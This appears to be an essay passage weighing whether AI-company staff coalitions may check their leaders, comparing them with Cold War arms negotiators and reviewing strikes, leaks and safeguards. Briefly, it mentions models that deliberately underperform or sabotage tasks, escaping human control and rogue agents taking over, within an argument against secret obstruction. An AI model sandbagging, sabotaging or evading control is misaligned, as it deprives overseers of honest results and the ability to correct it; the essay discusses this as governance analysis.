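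Officials and government scientists face much heavier penalties than AI researchers do. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, received a 14-year prison sentence in 1950. An AI researcher who gives a rival a secret design is more likely to face dismissal and a lawsuit. The lighter penalties make it easier to join a coalition, but a company can dismiss staff quickly because it does not have to prove a case in court first, as a prosecutor does. OpenAI dismissed three researchers without publishing any evidence against them.

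Governments can use milder penalties too. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly over his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. No court had convicted him of anything, but he lost his official influence on nuclear policy. A company can do much the same to a safety researcher by taking her off a project, and outsiders may never hear about it.

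### Checking each other and serving the public

Arms-control officials could check what the other side told them, because their governments had satellites that could count missile silos and seismometers that could detect explosions. In 1986 a group of American scientists set up seismometers near a major Soviet test site, by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Satellites can show that a company has built a larger data centre, but not whether it is training a looped transformer there. Employees often can tell, but they aren't free to tell a rival's staff. Coalition members therefore have more trouble checking each other than the superpowers did. The members are also more important to any agreement, because they would have to do much of the checking that states did with satellites and seismometers.

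Officials of rival states have duties to different peoples. An American negotiator who conceded too much to the Soviet Union might have made Americans less safe and Russians safer, so his colleagues had good reason to be suspicious when a Soviet counterpart was friendly. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic live in the same country, and a model that escaped human control would threaten all of them. An employee who helped slow both companies might cost shareholders money without making the public any less safe. This makes a staff coalition easier to justify to outsiders than one between officials of rival states.

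Objections based on the public interest may be harder to justify inside a company than inside a government. An official can tell a minister that a policy is bad for the country, and the minister has to treat this as a relevant objection. Company directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Their staff can appeal to that purpose even when a delay would reduce profits. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations, so their staff have a weaker argument and may have to show that an unsafe model would eventually be bad for business.

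### Two private understandings

In July 1982, with official talks on nuclear missiles in Europe stalled, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package during a walk in the mountains near Geneva. It went beyond Nitze's instructions. The United States would give up its planned Pershing II missiles, the Soviet Union would reduce its SS-20s, and each side would have an equal number of launchers in Europe. Each man took the package home, and both governments rejected it.

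Suppose a safety lead at OpenAI and another at Anthropic, like Nitze and Kvitsinsky, take a walk together and agree that each company should give up a threatening new system, the looped transformer, if the other does too. Nitze and Kvitsinsky could discuss particular missiles because each government already knew about the other's. The safety leads would have to talk in general terms because their companies' designs are secret.

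Suppose an OpenAI employee and an Anthropic employee agree that neither company should build a particular design, and each takes the idea to her chief executive. President Reagan could have signed the arms-control package that Paul Nitze worked out with his Soviet counterpart in 1982, but he disliked its terms. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei might like the employees' terms, but their lawyers might still tell them that they can't agree to them together. Each could announce separately that his company won't build the design, but neither announcement would bind the other company, and either man could change his mind when a competitor released something better.

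If the executives refuse, the safety leads have options that the negotiators lacked. Nitze couldn't stop the Pershing missiles, which began to arrive in West Germany in November 1983. The safety leads can ask the engineers who would train the model to turn down the work, and can threaten to leave if the company goes ahead. These options depend on other people's willingness to act, so a safety lead who objects alone can probably do no more than Nitze did.

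Nitze and Kvitsinsky kept their jobs, and five years later their governments agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type. The safety leads could lose their jobs for having the conversation, especially if they arranged it on Signal. If one of them did, the other might have nobody left at the rival company whose word she trusted.

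## To whom a staff coalition answers

Paul Nitze answered to President Reagan, who rejected the arms control package Nitze had negotiated, and Reagan answered to American voters. If safety leads at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to block a looped transformer, and engineers at both companies backed them with a strike, these employees might get their way against both chief executives without having been chosen by any voter, shareholder or customer.

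### The argument for staff power

The case for letting staff do this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employees of AI developers see dangers before regulators or the public do.
2. Their leaders are under commercial pressure to carry on anyway.
3. Public authorities are too weak or too slow to stop those leaders.
4. Employees should therefore be able to check their leaders by acting together.

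Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the best-known case for the first premise. She argues that the engineers who build AI understand it better than the regulators trying to govern it or the executives deploying it, so executives and investors shouldn't decide alone what to build and whom it serves. As a precedent, she cites Hollywood writers and actors, who went on strike instead of waiting for Congress and won rules on how studios could use their scripts, voices and likenesses. Those rules mostly covered the strikers' own work, whereas an agreement to slow AI research would affect millions of people who had no part in it.

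Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, worries more about speed. He thinks there often won't be time to wait for legislation, so staff should object loudly inside their companies while journalists and campaigners press from outside. One of his examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could seek a halt to training, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. To renew the order after 45 days, it would have to prove both again. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Wiblin thought the planned changes still wouldn't let states halt a model, and he urged Anthropic's staff to keep pressing the company.

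Wiblin objects to letting a few people at one company, one official and one judge decide whether to gamble with everyone's lives. The same objection applies to a few engineers with a strike pledge. But he was asking Anthropic's staff to help more public authorities gain the power to stop a company. This is the easiest use of staff power to defend, because if it succeeds, staff have less to decide themselves.

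The third premise is partly right. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the White House accord of September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The government still had power over AI companies in 2026, as its treatment of Anthropic showed, but it lacked clear rules about when a training run was dangerous enough to stop.

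Even if all three premises are true, they show only that somebody should check the leaders of AI companies. Staff might still be the wrong people to do it.

### Whether staff are right about the danger

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to imaginary "Drone Safety Researchers" who earn vast sums for worrying that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while nobody pays experienced aviation engineers to study collisions with passenger jets. On this view, an inexperienced group has drawn money and attention to a speculative danger. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nvidia sold chips to the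 developers, so Huang stood to lose from a slowdown.

Staff know more than outsiders about only some questions. Those who read the logs know better than an aviation engineer what their model did during a test. They have no comparable advantage in forecasting whether AI will kill everyone within a decade. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) similarly criticizes Dario Amodei for not explaining how he reached his forecast that rogue agents could soon take over the internet.

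The investor Roy Bahat said in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". It is significant when cautious people change their minds, but these researchers read the same incident reports and belong to the same group chats, so their opinions are not fully independent.

Staff can reply that waiting for certainty also carries a risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that delaying a model for a month would cost its users $500 million in benefits, and that the feared disaster would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. A coalition that believes it would should publish its estimate and say what it would do with the month, because colleagues may doubt that another month of testing would lower the risk.

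### Unelected shareholders

Only a small minority of employees signed the July petition, and they selected themselves. Staff don't gain a mandate from the fact that the public didn't elect Sam Altman or Dario Amodei either, though defenders of staff power can fairly criticize the companies for it. Executives at least have legal authority to run a company, and directors can remove them and courts can hold them to their duties, while only a coalition's own members could remove its leaders.

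A vote would solve part of this problem, since an official majority union must win a secret ballot. The informal groups that Scott Alexander prefers in Astral Codex Ten would be freer to fight over model design, but they couldn't claim to speak for most of their colleagues.

Even a unanimous vote of researchers would leave out many of the people who build AI. Andrias lists contractors, cloud workers, data annotators and content moderators, spread across many firms. Some of them could lose their income in a researchers' strike they had no say in. People in most other countries have even less influence, because neither a vote at OpenAI nor an accord at the White House includes them.

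Employees' shares also weaken the second premise, since staff who own them are under commercial pressure too. The effect of owning shares depends on what the staff demand. Staff who ask their own company to cancel a training run would probably lose money if it agreed, which makes them more believable. If they ask for expensive rules that bind every developer, their shares might rise in value as smaller competitors struggle to comply.

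Mowshowitz reports that Jacob Coxon pledged to donate his equity after leaving Anthropic. The pledge is good evidence of his sincerity, but a coalition that required one would exclude nearly everyone who couldn't afford to do the same. Requiring members to disclose their shares would be a much smaller burden.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He was especially wary of Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Gomez accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but wants the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry. As The Straits Times quotes him, the dispute is over "who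 writes them, who gets to participate". Gomez was criticising companies, and Cohere competes with them, but his question is also worth asking about a staff coalition whose members all work for the largest developers.

Il Foglio suspects Anthropic of trying to raise its rivals' costs by accepting outside evaluators voluntarily, then asking governments to impose them on competitors. The newspaper thinks Amodei is playing both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell alcohol illegally while the legal shops were closed.

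AI researchers who ask for regulation may be sincere, but others can still profit from it, as bootleggers did from the limits on alcohol sales that Baptists sincerely supported. An employee therefore can't answer the cartel charge just by showing that she believes in the danger. She also needs to look at who would gain from her demand.

A strike pledge between the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't obviously protect those companies from Cohere, which could keep building while they held back. Their customers would bear more of the burden, because they would wait longer for better models. A law requiring every developer to host evaluators would be harder on small companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only wealthy, established businesses could meet such requirements.

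A coalition could reduce this problem by asking for rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power, as California's SB 53 does, and by inviting staff from smaller developers to help write them. The threshold wouldn't satisfy everyone, since a successful small company would eventually reach it.

### The officials' complaint

Officials who negotiate with an AI company want to know that its executives can keep their promises. Curi reports that policymakers are frustrated with companies that switch between opposing and supporting regulation, and a source close to the Trump administration blamed OpenAI's researchers for the company's loss of influence. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. An elected government might reasonably ask why its agreement with a company should depend on the approval of unelected employees.

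Alexander, by contrast, expects organised staff to make executives' promises more believable. He and the officials could both be right. Executives may discover unorganised dissent only after signing an agreement, whereas a group with published positions could warn them beforehand.

Published positions still leave open the question about elected government. Staff can say they are refusing only their own work, and the government remains free to hire another company or pass a law. This is convincing when other people can do the work. If only a few dozen researchers can, their refusal comes close to a veto over public policy, and they owe the public a much better explanation than an ordinary employee would.

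### Open refusal and hidden obstruction

An engineer who doesn't want to build a looped transformer can tell her manager that she won't, or she can accept the assignment and quietly do it badly. Either may delay the model, but the company can respond to the refusal by arguing with her, giving the job to someone else, dismissing her or deciding that she is right.

OpenAI's staff openly pressured the company over its political activity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages. It begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a company blog post on AI policy for employees. Executives knew that employees disagreed with them. Greg Brockman, the president, could have ignored the objections and accepted the consequences.

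Suppose instead that three engineers secretly misconfigure the looped transformer so that it does poorly in tests and executives cancel it. A colleague may have found a reliable way to monitor the design. She would tell the three if she knew what worried them, but she thinks the tests were honest, so she doesn't know they made a decision she could dispute. Other teams may plan their research around the false result. If the three later realise they were wrong, they would have to risk their jobs to correct the result.

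Hidden obstruction does particular harm in safety research. Safety teams try to catch models that deliberately underperform or sabotage their tasks. If employees secretly do the same, investigators may blame the model for what the employees did. They may also suspect a colleague and miss a model that really is sabotaging its work. A secret slowdown also works poorly as coordination, because Anthropic's staff couldn't tell whether OpenAI's staff were working slowly or had only said they would.

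Government has similar cases. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote in *Fear* (2018) that Gary Cohn, President Trump's economic adviser, took a letter ending a trade agreement with South Korea off the president's desk so that Trump wouldn't sign it. Cohn said the book didn't accurately portray his experience. If Woodward's account is right, Trump couldn't overrule Cohn because he didn't know Cohn had decided anything, and voters couldn't judge either man for the decision.

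Employees who reasonably fear being fired for open refusal can hide their names without hiding the act, so they don't need to obstruct in secret. An executive can read and reject a demand from anonymous signatories. Staff can also plan a strike privately, as long as they announce it when it begins. In an emergency, an engineer who thought a model was escaping might shut it down without asking anyone. She could still report the shutdown an hour later, so that others could restart the model if she was wrong.

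### Four acts compared

The same questions can help to judge other things that members of a coalition might do.

| | Who decided | Who can see it | Who can reverse it | Who bears the harm of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed public letter | Each signatory | Everyone | Leaders can refuse the request, and signatories can retract it | Mainly the signatories, unless someone acts on bad advice |
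| A report to a regulator | The employees who report | The regulator, and perhaps later a court | The regulator can close the case | The company and anyone wrongly accused |
| A private agreement to work slowly | The participants | Only the participants | Only the participants | Colleagues, customers and shareholders |
| Passing design details to a rival's safety team | The sender | The sender and the recipients | Nobody, once the recipients have read them | The sender's company, and the public if a dangerous design spreads |

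A public letter is the easiest action to justify because it leaves the decision with people who can say no, but for the same reason it may achieve little. A report to a regulator can have more effect, and the public doesn't have to trust the employee's judgement, since officials can demand documents and hear the company's side. Even a confidential report is therefore open to correction, unlike a secret slowdown. However, its value depends on finding an authority that is competent and willing to act, and the law protects only some of these reports.

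The private agreement to work slowly fails on nearly every question. The participants could improve it by making it public, but the company could then probably dismiss them for refusing part of their work. A complete strike with published terms would be easier to defend, because executives could learn the conditions before breaking them and everyone could see when it had begun.

Passing on a design is harder to judge, since the sender may be right that both companies are about to build something dangerous. But she can't control what happens to the design once she shares it. She might want Anthropic's safety team to refuse it, but one of its members might show it to an engineer who wants to build it. Unlike a private slowdown, which ends when the participants stop, telling Anthropic how OpenAI's model works can't be undone. The sender could usually get the danger examined with less risk by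 taking it to a public authority or, if her company permits, to an outside evaluator.

### Safeguards

A coalition can make its decisions easier to see and correct, even though it can't hold a public election. It first needs to show that its members are real. The organisers of the February letter on military use verified even anonymous signatories, according to Engadget. A public body will check the membership of the unions at Google DeepMind. A coalition across companies could ask an independent lawyer to hold its membership list and certify how many members work at each developer.

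A standing coalition also needs published rules on who may speak for it, how many members must approve a strike and how someone can leave, because it will make decisions that nobody could foresee when they joined. A single letter needs few such rules, since each signatory has read the text. The British unions have rule books and elected leaders.

Press accounts of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff mention no such rules. Alexander calls the people leading the organising effort "smart and trustworthy" but does not name them. His word may reassure a nervous recruit who knows him, but it gives the public no way to check his claim.

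A coalition that kept its funding secret would also be easy to criticise. The American Conservative attacks METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, over its funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine claims that METR gets money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This link is indirect and doesn't show that METR has favoured Anthropic. The magazine also claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would be a much more direct conflict of interest.

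A staff coalition can expect similar scrutiny, so it would do better to name its funders before critics find them. Its negotiators could also publish the approximate value of their shares in each developer, while ordinary members keep theirs private. The July petition lists signatories' employers and often their job titles, but not their shareholdings. British unions file accounts with a public regulator, but these don't show which members own Google shares.

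Outside lawyers who are not paid by any developer should review any joint action before members take part. Psst already advises individual technology workers. They need this advice because, according to a warning Alexander passes on, companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. Someone agonising over whether to reveal a document probably opens it more often than most. A coalition planning matching strikes would also need a competition lawyer.

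The last safeguard is a route to public authorities, which the law already gives some employees in California and the European Union. A coalition's rules could commit it to giving such an authority evidence of serious danger no later than the day it calls a strike. The July petition and the worker organisations' statements on military AI called for government action, which left the decision to people the public could vote out.

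A coalition could also say when it would give up a demand. It might agree to call off its strike if lawmakers created an authority with the power to stop a training run, and that authority examined the model and approved it. Members who still objected could refuse to work on the model themselves, but they could no longer say they were acting because nobody else would.
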